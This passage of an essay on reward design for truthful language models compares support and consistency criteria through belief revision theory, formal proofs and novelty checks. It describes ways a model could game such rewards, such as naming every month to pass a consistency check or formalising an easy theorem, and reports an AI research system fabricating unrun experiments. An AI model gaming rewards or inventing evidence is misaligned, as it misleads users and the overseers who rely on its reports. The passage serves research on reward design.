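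This weakens the argument from *Hepps* for a consistency criterion. The Supreme Court put the burden of proof on Hepps, who knew his own business and had a strong incentive to look for evidence. He testified at length that the articles were false and cross-examined their author. Binary RAR's verifier can read only a few stored passages, and it can't search further if they don't mention the invented detail.

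## Belief revision and the need for reasons

A court usually decides a case once, on the evidence presented at trial, but a corpus keeps changing as people publish new findings and withdraw old ones. Belief revision theory, which logicians and computer scientists have developed since the 1980s, studies how to change a set of beliefs when new information arrives. One of its long-running disputes is whether a belief needs a reason or only has to fit with the other beliefs, which is close to the choice between support and consistency.

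### The AGM theory

In *On the logic of theory change* (1985), Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson set out the dominant theory of belief revision, known as AGM after their initials. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything the sentences logically imply. Nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) follows the philosopher Isaac Levi in treating the set as what the person is committed to believing.

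Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, gives an example that we can shorten to three sentences:

1. All European swans are white.
2. The bird in the trap is a swan.
3. The bird in the trap comes from Europe.

Together they imply that the bird is white. Let *K* be the set containing these three sentences and all their consequences. AGM has three operations for changing *K*.

*Expansion*, written *K* + *p*, adds a sentence *p* to a set of beliefs *K*, along with everything that follows from the two together, and removes nothing. If someone weighs the bird and reports ten kilos, the expanded set also contains "Some European swan weighs ten kilos".

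*Contraction*, written *K* ÷ *p*, removes a sentence without adding a new one. Giving up the belief that the bird is white means deleting that sentence and at least one of the other three, because those three together imply it.

*Revision*, written *K* \* *p*, adds a sentence and removes whatever would conflict with it. Suppose someone looks into the trap and sees a black bird, so that *p* is "The bird isn't white". The standard definition of revision, called the Levi identity, combines the other two operations:

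*K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ not-*p*) + *p*

The person first gives up the belief that the bird is white and then adds that it isn't.

Logic alone doesn't determine which of the three sentences to give up. In AGM, the choice depends on *entrenchment*, a ranking of beliefs by how valuable they are to the person's thinking. The person gives up the least entrenched beliefs first. A belief can't be more entrenched than anything it implies. When the person removes a sentence *r*, another belief *q* survives only if "*r* or *q*" is more entrenched than *r*.

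Suppose an ornithologist has examined the bird and read the ring on its leg, so sentences 2 and 3 have an entrenchment of 2, while sentence 1 has only 1. The belief that the bird is white depends on all three, so let it have 1 as well. "The bird is white or it is a swan" follows from sentence 2, so its entrenchment is at least 2. Because that is higher than 1, the person keeps sentence 2, and keeps sentence 3 for the same reason. The person then has to give up sentence 1, since all three together would again imply that the bird is white, and ends up believing that some European swans aren't white.

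If sentence 3 were the least entrenched, she would keep the other two and conclude that the bird came from outside Europe. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Gärdenfors's original idea as favouring general laws over single facts because laws explain more. That would lead to this second result. Entrenchment here means a belief's value to one person's inquiry, not how many people share it.

### What AGM doesn't decide

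If *K* doesn't contain the negation of *p*, revising *K* by *p* is the same as expanding it by *p*. New information that is consistent with the set is added, as with the bird's weight, even if nothing in *K* supports it. Gärdenfors notes that a sentence can be accepted in the theory without any justification.

AGM only describes how to absorb a claim that someone has already decided to accept, so it doesn't support the consistency criterion, though it seems to. One of its postulates, Success, requires the revised set to contain any new sentence, even one that contradicts the old set, such as the report of the black bird. A developer who based rewards on AGM would have to reward contradicted claims too, and correct the corpus whenever the model disagreed with it. For a truthfulness reward, the developer first needs a way to decide whether a claim should be accepted at all.

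### Harman's two principles

The philosopher Gilbert Harman's 1986 book *Change in View* compares two principles for dropping beliefs. Feldman (1989) summarises them in a review. On the *coherence theory*, a person should drop a belief only if she positively believes that her reasons for it are no good. On the *foundations theory*, she should keep track of her original justifications and drop any belief that lacks an adequate one.

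Harman preferred the coherence theory. He argued that people generally can't remember why they came to believe something, so the foundations theory would require them to abandon most of their beliefs, and that trying to remember every reason would clutter their minds. In *Harman's hardness arguments*, Millgram (1991) criticises the inference that one method must be rational because the other is too hard. Harman's argument is even weaker for a training system, because a computer can easily store the passage that supports each verdict.

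The foundations theory matches the support criterion fairly well, since both reject claims without adequate backing. The coherence theory resembles the consistency criterion, since both keep a claim unless there is a reason to reject it. But Harman's principle applies to beliefs a person already holds and presumably had some reason to adopt, whereas the consistency criterion also rewards details the model has just made up.

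Under the more permissive of Harman's two principles, a person drops a belief when she discovers that her reasons for it were bad, even if nothing contradicts the belief. A consistency criterion is more permissive still, because it takes no account of reasons and would let her keep the belief.

Feldman thought that Harman had missed the obvious possibility that a belief can gain a new justification after losing its first one. Feldman no longer knew how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that he was usually right about prominent politicians and that nobody had corrected him recently. By contrast, if he believed without a forecast or a similar track record that next Sunday would be sunny, he would be unjustified, even though nothing undermined the belief. On this view, a model's record on similar claims could justify a claim that the corpus doesn't address.

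### Keeping a record of reasons

In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle built a program that records why it holds each belief. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes this method, called *reason maintenance*. Each reason lists beliefs that must be present, beliefs that must be absent, and a conclusion that the program accepts when both conditions hold. The program keeps a belief only if a noncircular argument leads to it from the premises. If the only reason for A is B and the only reason for B is A, it keeps neither.

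An AGM belief set has no such record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* gives an example of why this can matter. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

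AGM can represent the difference by giving Abe and Bob different priorities among their beliefs. Another method is to store a *belief base*, which contains only the beliefs that a person holds independently. The person's other beliefs follow from the base and are dropped when the base no longer supports them.

### A withdrawn study

Suppose a journal publishes a study reporting that a herbal tea lowers blood pressure, then retracts it because the measurements were faulty. The retraction removes the evidence that the tea works, but it isn't evidence that the tea doesn't work.

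Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, call such information an *undercutting defeater*, a reason to doubt the connection between the evidence and the conclusion. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to think the conclusion is false. If an object looks red, for example, learning that it is under a red light undercuts the inference that it is red, but isn't a reason to think it is some other color, because red objects look red under red light too.

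In Doyle's system, the reason for believing the claim about the tea could require "A study found this effect" to be present and "The study has been withdrawn" to be absent. When the program receives notice of the withdrawal, that reason no longer holds, and the program drops the belief unless it has another reason for it.

The two training criteria treat the claim "This tea lowers blood pressure" as follows, if the developer removes the study from the corpus when the journal withdraws it:

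| What the corpus contains | Verdict | Support reward | Consistency reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study | Supported | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing about the tea's effect | Silent | 0 | 1 |
| A second, independent study with the same result | Supported | 1 | 1 |
| A later trial that finds no effect | Contradicted | 0 | 0 |
| Only newspaper reports of the withdrawn study | Supported | 1 | 1 |

The criteria differ only in the second row. Under the support criterion, the claim loses its reward as soon as it loses its supporting evidence. Under the consistency criterion, it keeps the full reward until someone publishes evidence against it. That may never happen, because researchers have little reason to test a tea that no sound study supports.

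The support criterion seems better here. After the withdrawal, the probability that the tea works should return to roughly what it was before the study, which is probably low for an arbitrary herbal remedy. But if the tea had a long record of success that the corpus didn't include, the support criterion would withhold the reward from a claim that was probably true.

The last row shows a weakness of both criteria. The newspapers' only evidence is the study, so a reason maintenance system that recorded this would drop their reports along with the study. A verifier that only compares a claim with a text would still mark the claim as supported. Requiring support therefore isn't the same as tracking reasons, unless the developer also records which documents depend on which. In either case, a model that learned the claim before the withdrawal will probably keep making it until further training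 changes its answer.

Pollock and Gillies use undercutting defeaters to argue against AGM. The notice of withdrawal is logically consistent with the claim about the tea, so AGM would add the notice and keep the claim, even though the notice undercuts the claim's support. New information can therefore be consistent with all the old beliefs and still be a reason to give one up.

A defender of AGM could reply that the person should also remove the claim from her beliefs, which the theory calls contraction. But AGM doesn't determine when to do this, and its Recovery postulate for contraction causes another problem. The postulate requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores everything lost in the removal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra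 had any children. When a reliable source later tells her that Cleopatra did have a child, Recovery requires her to believe again that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, although her only source for either is a novel.

### Gärdenfors's defence and Doyle's reply

In a 1990 paper that Doyle quotes, Gärdenfors argued that the burden of keeping track of the sources of beliefs far outweighs the benefit. He reasoned that people seldom have to withdraw a justification, so the great majority of beliefs would stay justified even without records. This is plausible for birthplaces and the dates of battles, but less so for medical findings.

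Gärdenfors also argued that an entrenchment ranking already contains much of the information about reasons. Suppose a person believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. She then gives up the belief that it is raining. Whether she still believes in the hat depends on which of these is more entrenched:

- "If Oscar is wearing his hat, it is raining."
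- "If it isn't raining, Oscar is wearing his hat."

If rain is his only reason for wearing the hat, the first is more entrenched and the belief about the hat is given up. If he wears it in any weather, the second is more entrenched and the belief stays. The ranking can therefore give the right result without a separate record of reasons.

Doyle replied that the two approaches differ less than Gärdenfors and Harman had claimed. His program is also designed to change as few beliefs as possible. It can imitate Harman's principle by giving each belief a default reason that holds as long as the statement "This belief has been directly challenged" is absent from the program's beliefs.

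The same device turns a consistency criterion into a kind of support criterion by counting the absence of a challenge as support. The disagreement is then about whether that absence is a good reason to believe the claim. As with the picnic guests who hadn't declined, this depends on whether a challenge would have appeared if the claim were false.

Doyle also disputed the argument about the work involved. If an entrenchment ranking contains all the information about reasons, someone has to update it whenever the reasons change, and that should take roughly as much work as updating the reasons themselves. He thought it would usually be easier to record the reasons and calculate the ranking from them.

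He found a further problem when a belief has more than one reason. Gärdenfors had discussed a definition under which A is a reason for B if giving up A means giving up B too. If two independent studies show that the tea works, a person can stop trusting either one and still believe that it works, so neither study would count as a reason. Gärdenfors acknowledged that the definition was inadequate because it allowed circles of reasons.

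Other researchers have questioned whether AGM is a coherence theory. In *Coherentist Contraction*, Hansson gives an example in which he believes that he posted a letter and that a colleague in Buenos Aires has read it. It would be incoherent for him to give up only the belief that he posted it, unless he learned of another way the letter could have arrived. But his remaining beliefs would be logically consistent, and AGM allows this contraction. Hansson and Olsson, in *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999), conclude that the usual reading of AGM as a coherence theory appears untenable.

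Coherence requires beliefs to help explain one another, whereas consistency only requires that they don't conflict. An invented prize may be consistent with everything in a person's biography without being connected to any of it. Philosophical arguments for coherence therefore give little support to a reward that checks only for contradictions.

### Checking claims singly or jointly

Two claims can each be consistent with the evidence and still contradict each other. Suppose the corpus doesn't mention an official's birth month. "She was born in March" is consistent with the corpus, and so is "She was born in April", but they can't both be true.

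Claims that a consistent corpus entails can never conflict in this way. The proof uses two definitions. A set of sentences is consistent if all of them are true in some possible situation, and a corpus *K* entails a claim if the claim is true in every situation in which all of *K* is true.

1. Suppose *K* is consistent and entails the claims *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ.
2. Because *K* is consistent, all of *K* is true in some situation *w*.
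3. Because *K* entails each claim, each claim is true in *w*.
4. All the claims are therefore true together in *w*, so they are consistent with one another and with *K*.

The proof fails at step 3 for the claims about the official's birthday. The March claim is true in one situation that fits the corpus and the April claim is true in another, but there is no situation where both are true.

The support criterion offers a weaker guarantee than this in practice, because real corpora contain contradictions. If one page dates an event to March and another dates it to April, a careless verifier might find both claims supported. Verifiers also accept evidence that falls short of entailment. Suppose the corpus states that a raffle sold 1,000 tickets and that exactly one won. For each ticket, the claim that it lost is 99.9% likely to be true. If a verifier accepted all 1,000 claims, they would together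 imply that no ticket won, which contradicts the corpus.

The problem is much more serious under a consistency criterion, because it can arise without any conflict in the corpus or error by the verifier. If the verifier checks claims one at a time, a model can name all twelve months in turn and earn full reward for each, although at least eleven of the claims are false. Under a support criterion, none of the claims would earn any reward.

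A developer can reduce the problem by checking claims together. Comparing every pair of claims, which takes 435 comparisons for a biography with 30 claims, can still miss contradictions. For example, any two of the claims "Anna is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Carl" and "Carl is older than Anna" are consistent, but all three can't be true. The verifier has to consider the whole answer along with the corpus, which is easier if it reads complete responses, as in Binary RAR.

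Another option is to add each accepted claim to the corpus before checking the next one. If the corpus doesn't settle which month an official was born in and the model first writes "March", the verifier accepts it and then finds "April" contradicted. If the model writes "April" first, the verifier accepts "April" instead. Under AGM revision, the later claim would replace the earlier one. Under either rule, the month that is kept depends on the order of the claims, which is not evidence of when the official was born.

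Even a perfect joint check of each answer doesn't prevent conflicts between answers. During training, the model might write "March" in one response and "April" in another, and both would pass. The reward doesn't favor either, so the model could keep giving different users different answers. To prevent this, a developer would have to compare answers with each other, as in the self-consistency training that Pres and colleagues propose, though the model might still settle on the wrong month.

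### Revision that can refuse new information

The Success postulate is the most controversial of AGM's basic rules for revision, because a person may reasonably find some statements too implausible to accept. Pollock and Gillies give the example of someone who sees pink elephants but knows that she is hallucinating, and so shouldn't believe the elephants are there. They argue that a theory of revision has to add a sentence together with the argument for it, so that the argument can be weighed against what the person already knows.

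Several theories drop the postulate and allow a person to reject new information. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes four:

| Method | What happens to a new sentence |
|---|---|
| Semi-revision | If it conflicts with old beliefs, it gets in only if it has more epistemic value than they do |
| Screened revision | It gets in if it is consistent with a protected core of beliefs |
| Credibility-limited revision | It gets in if it belongs to a set of credible sentences |
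| Selective revision | Part of it may get in while the rest stays out |

Semi-revision and screened revision protect old beliefs against conflicting claims, but they still accept any claim consistent with everything the person believes. Both would therefore accept an invented birthday that contradicts none of those beliefs. Unlike both training criteria, semi-revision also lets a new claim displace an old belief that contradicts it, if the new claim is valuable enough.

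Credibility-limited revision can reject a claim even if nothing contradicts it. It works like a support criterion if the credible sentences are those that the corpus supports, and like a consistency criterion if they are all those that the corpus doesn't contradict. The method doesn't specify which sentences are credible, so a developer who adopts it still has to decide that.

Selective revision is useful for claims with several parts. If the corpus confirms everything in the earlier claim about Jensen Huang and NVIDIA except California, VeriScore gives the claim no credit. Selective revision could accept the founder and the year but leave out the place. A reward could do the same if the verifier judged each part separately, but every answer would require more checks.

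## New true claims that no source yet states

A corpus can lack a true claim because nobody has published it yet. This matters most to developers who train models to do research, because no corpus contains the most valuable things those models could write.

### Three kinds of new claim

Suppose a corpus contains two surveys of a lake. The first put its surface at 30 square kilometres in 1990, and the second put it at 20 in 2020. A model makes four claims that no document states:

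- *The lake shrank by a third between 1990 and 2020.* This follows from the two surveys.
- *The mud on the lake bed contains lead.* Nobody has looked, but a laboratory could settle it with a few samples.
- *The lake will be dry by 2100.* This is a conjecture. The surveys don't imply it, and no test could settle it today.
- *A small plane crashed into the lake in 1962.* The model made this up.

| Claim | Support by quotation | Support by inference | Consistency |
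|---|---|---|---|
| Shrank by a third | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lead in the mud | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dry by 2100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plane crash | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the verifier requires a passage that states the claim, roughly as GopherCite's raters did, it rewards none of the four claims. A verifier that may also draw inferences can do the subtraction and reward the first claim. The consistency criterion rewards all four, so the model gets the same reward for the claim about the plane crash as for the one that follows from the subtraction.

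However, the inferences a verifier accepts need a limit. The lake lost 10 square kilometres in 30 years, so at that rate the remaining 20 would be gone by 2080. A lenient verifier might find the claim about 2100 supported, even though neither survey backs the assumption that the lake will keep shrinking. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that automated literature reviews separate reported observations, the researchers' own hypotheses and the reviewing system's conclusions. This matters most when a system connects two fields that have ignored each other, because usually no paper supports the connection.

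### Support from a proof

Theorems follow from axioms much as the lake's shrinkage follows from the surveys, but finding a proof can take decades. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

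A literature search would have found nothing on the new results, so a support criterion based on that search would have given the model no reward for any of them. A consistency criterion would have fully rewarded correct solutions, but also wrong ones, unless a published result happened to conflict with them.

But a model can also produce support, so a developer doesn't have to find it in a corpus. The mathematician Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking, with software such as Lean. About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from Xena, a project that teaches mathematicians to use the software.

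The proof checker Lean can accept a new theorem as soon as a model proves it, even if no source states it, because Lean checks whether each step of the proof follows from earlier ones. If a proof fails, the theorem may still be true, and showing that it is false would require a proof of its negation.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. That is weak evidence for formal checking, because all three withdrawals came from one error and more than half of the 722 manuscripts had no code. The better argument is that Lean checks every step, so it would reject a proof that depends on a wrong sign.

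However, Lean checks the theorem stated in the code, which may differ from the one in the manuscript. Xena gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the theorem is false and unprovable if the code states it for all natural numbers. A mistake that makes the theorem trivially true, such as including a condition that no number can meet, is more dangerous in a reward because an empty proof then earns full credit.

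A correct proof can support less than the manuscript's main claim. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One manuscript's main theorem is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the manuscript's code covers only a corollary. If a developer rewarded every manuscript whose code compiled, the model could get credit for a hard theorem by formalising an easy one.

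To prevent this, the developer could write the formal statement and leave only the proof to the model. Writing or checking the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions behind its statement of the theorem take up around 5,600 lines of code.

### Support from a test

Someone has to collect evidence to find out whether there is lead in the mud, because no proof can settle it. The verifier then has to judge the claim by that evidence instead of by the literature.

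The evaluation of *Kosmos* (2025), an AI system for scientific research, shows how much the kind of check matters. Evaluators tried to reproduce claims about data with their own analysis, looked up claims about the literature, and marked each claim "supported", "refuted" or "unsure". "Refuted" meant that their analysis contradicted the claim if it was about data, but only that the literature didn't support it if it was about the literature. For literature claims, "unsure" covered completely inconclusive literature and claims too unclear to evaluate. An evaluator who applied the literature rule to a new finding could therefore mark it "refuted" just because it was new.

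AI agents can now do some of this checking. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), two agents each wrote reports on the research questions of 20 published papers. A judge model found no contradiction between the papers' central conclusions and those of the 39 reports it could compare. This is encouraging, but the judge checked for contradictions, so a report with a vaguer conclusion could also have passed. The judge was also the model that had written about half of the reports.

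A model that produces its own evidence can also fabricate it. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports that several AI-written papers described extra experiments the system had never run, although the system's instructions forbade this. The fabrications tended to be in secondary analyses, where a reviewer is less likely to notice them. A verifier that reads only the finished paper would treat these descriptions as evidence, so it also needs the experiments' code and output.

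Those records also limit what the model may conclude. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a case in which an AI research system had complete results for a method as a whole but not for each of its components. The system therefore reported how well the method worked and made no claim about which component was responsible.

Speed is another obstacle in training. Even VeriScore's web searches were too slow until Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sped them up. Short calculations and some proof checks can be fast enough, but nobody can sample a lake bed in a few seconds. Rewards for producing support will therefore work much sooner for mathematics, programming and data analysis than for field biology.

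### Popper and bold conjectures

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that science needs claims like the one about 2100, which go beyond the evidence. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he argued that no number of observations can establish a general law, because the next one might contradict it, while a single observation can refute a law. Scientists who asserted only what the evidence establishes would have no laws. Popper wanted scientists to propose bold conjectures and then try hard to refute them.

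For Popper, a bold claim rules out a lot. "The lake will be dry by 2100" rules out far more than "The lake will change", so it tells us more but is less likely to be true. Rewarding claims that are likely to pass a check therefore favours the vaguer claim. This is a serious objection to the support criterion, and it fits what happened when Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded precision and their model drifted towards safe generalities.

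It is tempting to read Popper as a defender of the consistency criterion, since both let a claim stand until something refutes it. But he gave a conjecture credit, which he called *corroboration*, only for passing severe tests. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he measured the severity of a test by comparing two probabilities. One way to write the comparison is

severity = P(result, given the conjecture and background knowledge) / P(result, given background knowledge alone)

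His favourite example was Einstein's general theory of relativity, which predicted that the sun would bend starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure. Astronomers tested this during the eclipse of 1919. Suppose they had given the predicted result a 10% chance on background knowledge alone, and a 90% chance if Einstein was right. The severity of the test would then be 90% divided by 10%, or 9.

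Now suppose that a survey in 2030 finds that the lake has shrunk further. The conjecture about 2100 might make this result 95% likely, but the first two surveys alone would already have made it 90% likely. The severity is only about 1.06, so the conjecture gets very little credit for predicting the result correctly.

The claim about the plane crash has been tested even less severely. Two surveys of the lake's surface would contain nothing against it whether or not a plane had crashed, so the severity of checking it against them is exactly 1. The claim has passed no serious test and so has no corroboration, but a consistency criterion still gives it full reward. Popper's argument is a good reason to let a model propose conjectures and to test them, but not to reward them as if they had already passed.

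The consistency criterion doesn't encourage bold claims either. "The lake will change" and "The lake will be dry by 2100" both score 1 if nothing contradicts them, and the bolder claim is more likely to be contradicted.

A model can often state a conjecture as a conditional instead of asserting it. "If the lake keeps shrinking at the same rate, it will be dry by 2080" follows from the surveys, so training that requires support can still reward it if the verifier accepts inferences. The reader gets most of the information and can see the assumption behind it.

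### Telling new ideas from known ones

A developer who wanted to exempt new claims from the support requirement would first have to recognise them. Many AI research systems already include a novelty check that discards ideas others have published. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares seven of these checks with its own, ClaimNov, on 1,060 research proposals.

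For one test, they had a language model disguise 95 recent papers as new proposals, with four disguises per paper. A good check should reject a disguised proposal when the original paper is in the reference list, and accept it when the researchers take the original out. They also collected 400 model-generated ideas that no paper in the reference list covered but that later papers at least partly realised. A good check should accept those. These are the results for five of the checks:

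| Check | Disguises rejected, original in the list (of 380) | Disguises rejected, original removed (of 380) | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |

The filter at the top catches every copy, but only because it rejects nearly everything. ARC, which compares keywords, never rejects a new idea but misses most copies. CoI-Agent and ClaimNov do well at both catching copies and accepting new ideas, and the difference between them isn't statistically significant after accounting for proposals that share a source.

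ClaimNov splits a proposal into claims. For each one, it rates from 1 to 5 how fully each of the closest earlier claims covers it. A judge model then uses all the ratings to accept or reject the proposal as a whole. When Liu and colleagues instead rejected a proposal if any central claim seemed to be covered, the share of rejections among ideas that were later realised rose from 1.5% to 56.8%. Most new work builds on something known, so a check that demands novelty in every part rejects good research. Liu and colleagues also added one published contribution to each of 100 new ideas. ClaimNov accepted 91 of these mixtures, and CoI-Agent accepted 76.

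These checks also differ in how they treat an idea when there isn't enough evidence to judge it. AI Scientist v1 rejects an idea if it hasn't reached a decision after ten rounds of searching, while CoI-Agent accepts an idea if its search finds nothing.

The test was easier than real use in one respect, because each check searched a list of at most 400 papers instead of the whole literature. The test also covered only AI research, and the model that wrote the disguises also made the final judgment in nearly all the checks.

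Even a perfect novelty check couldn't distinguish a discovery from a made-up claim. The plane crash is also new, since no earlier source states it. Researchers went on to pursue the 400 later-realised ideas, but that doesn't mean the ideas were right. Liu and colleagues suggest using ClaimNov as a reward for training AI scientists, but a model trained on that reward alone could score well with claims that are new but false. A novelty check is more useful for choosing which claims are worth trying to prove or test by experiment when the sources are silent.

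### A discovery system graded on its citations

*Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches a collection of documents for insights nobody has asked about. One agent explores a hypothesis and proposes an insight. A second agent, the verifier, splits the insight into smaller claims, looks for evidence on each, and scores each claim 1 or 0. A claim gets 0 if the verifier runs out of turns before settling it. The insight goes into a report only if its average score is high enough, so Nomad tests its own discoveries for support.

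In one run, Nomad connected a labour report showing a fall in workers' share of national income with a World Health Organization plan to train more health workers. It proposed that hiring more health and care workers could offset some of the damage from automation. Neither document made this connection. The verifier found support for five facts behind the idea, such as a projected shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030, and gave the insight 8 out of 10. But the new claim joining those facts lacked support, and the verifier described the effect on workers' share of income as still inferential and in need of economic modelling.

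Jia and colleagues then grade the finished reports on how well the cited sources support them. A claim scores 1 if a source fully supports it, 0.5 for partial support, 0.3 if it has no citation, 0.25 if nobody can retrieve the source, and 0 if the source doesn't support it. An honest new conclusion will usually have no citation and score 0.3, which is more than the 0 it would get for citing an irrelevant source.

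When the systems worked from a supplied set of documents, Nomad's reports scored 50.9 out of 100 on health and development and 45.5 on AI research. OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored 74.5 and 82.4, although a judge model rated its reports as less original than Nomad's. Some of the gap may come from new conclusions that no source could support, but careless citation would also lower the score, and the totals don't distinguish between the two causes.

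Nomad's developers use this score for evaluation, not training. Using it as a reward would work against the system's purpose. A report with nine fully supported facts and one new, uncited conclusion scores 0.93, and deleting the conclusion raises the score to 1.

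## True claims that contradict the consensus

A corpus compiled in 1500 would have stated that the sun goes round the Earth. If a developer used that corpus to check a model's claims during training, and the model claimed that the Earth goes round the sun, the verifier would mark the claim as contradicted. The claim would earn 0 under both criteria, whatever the value of *v*. Requiring only consistency instead of support therefore lets a model make new claims, but not correct the corpus.

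A support criterion pushes a model towards the consensus harder than a consistency criterion does. If the consensus is that the sun goes round the Earth, a support criterion gives that claim a score of 1 and "I don't know" a score of 0. A consistency criterion gives both a score of 1, so the model can avoid the question without lowering its score.

They also differ on open questions where experts lean towards one answer. On two such questions, the answer experts favoured turned out to be wrong in autumn 2026.

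### The exponent that many expected to be 2

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the schoolbook method of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about *n*^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power that any method can approach. It can't be lower than 2, because the answer has *n*² entries to fill in. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts that by 2024 researchers had shown the exponent to be at most about 2.371.

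Many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2, though nobody had a proof. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) attributed opinions on the question to "a sense of how the world should be". On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is 9/4.

Imagine training a model on this question a few months earlier. The corpus then showed that the exponent was between 2 and 2.371 and that many researchers expected 2. A careful verifier would find it silent on both "It is 2" and "It is 9/4". A careless verifier would treat the expectation as evidence, and find the first claim supported and the second contradicted. The table applies the filter that perfect training would produce to an invented reference model:

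| Answer | Before training | Support, careful | Consistency, careful | Support, careless | Consistency, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Many researchers expect 2" | 50% | 100% | 50% | 62.5% | 52.6% |
| "It is 2" | 30% | 0% | 30% | 37.5% | 31.6% |
| "It is 9/4" | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 15% | 0% | 15% | 0% | 15.8% |

With a careful verifier, the support criterion produces a model that accurately reports what researchers think and never guesses. This is good for most users, but the right answer is lost. The consistency criterion keeps the right answer only because it changes nothing, so it also keeps six times as many claims that the exponent is 2.

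When the verifier is careless, the right answer disappears under both criteria. The support criterion does more damage because it also removes "I don't know" and makes the false answer more common than it is under the consistency criterion.

### What "widely believed" is evidence for

The other failed expectation concerned 3-SAT, a logic problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three variables to have a given value, true or false. The problem is to determine whether any assignment of values meets all the conditions. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* > 0, where *n* is the number of variables.

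The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm whose exponent grows like *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*). This is slower than linear growth, so for any positive *c* the exponent falls below *cn* once the formula is large enough. The proof came with Lean code, and two researchers soon posted simpler versions.

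*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes, unchanged, a note Gasarch wrote two years earlier on why he believed ETH. He called the hypothesis widely believed. His reasons were his own opinion and many people's failure to find a faster algorithm, which he said was not mathematical evidence. He gave the same reasons for two other conjectures about the speed of algorithms, and AI systems refuted those as well.

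Inferring from failed attempts that no fast algorithm exists is an argument from ignorance, so its strength depends on how likely researchers were to find one if it existed. If the odds were even before anyone tried, failure would lower the probability that one exists to about 5% if researchers had a 95% chance of finding an existing algorithm, but only to 33% if they had a 50% chance. A verifier can't distinguish these cases from the phrase "widely believed" alone.

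"Most experts believe ETH" doesn't contradict "ETH is false", since both can be true, and in September 2026 both were. Expert opinion is still evidence, often very good evidence, but its value depends on what the experts know. One check is to delete every sentence in the corpus about what people believe and see whether the verdict changes. The corpus would still contradict "The Earth is flat", because it also contains measurements, but it would have neither supported nor contradicted "ETH is false".

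A verifier can make a similar mistake with conditional results. Researchers had proved, for example, that if ETH is true, finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances among *n* people takes exponential time. A careless verifier could drop the "if" and mark the conclusion as supported. Such conclusions lost their support when ETH failed, like the claim about the herbal tea after the journal withdrew the study, but Fortnow points out that this doesn't make them false.

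Checking dates helps avoid both mistakes. Gasarch's note supports the claim that researchers widely believed ETH in 2024, but not that they believe it now. A verifier that ignored dates would find thousands of pages supporting the old view and only a handful contradicting it, and could easily accept the old view. Recency isn't enough, since a careless web page from December 2026 may still repeat the old view. The verifier also has to give more weight to a proof than to any number of reports of opinion.

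### When a model's output becomes evidence

A consensus in the corpus can also come from the models themselves. Take the official whose birth month no source records, and suppose she was actually born in April:

1. A model writes that she was born in March. A consistency criterion rewards this, because nothing contradicts it.
2. Users copy the claim onto websites.
3. The developer of the next model collects a new corpus, which includes those websites.
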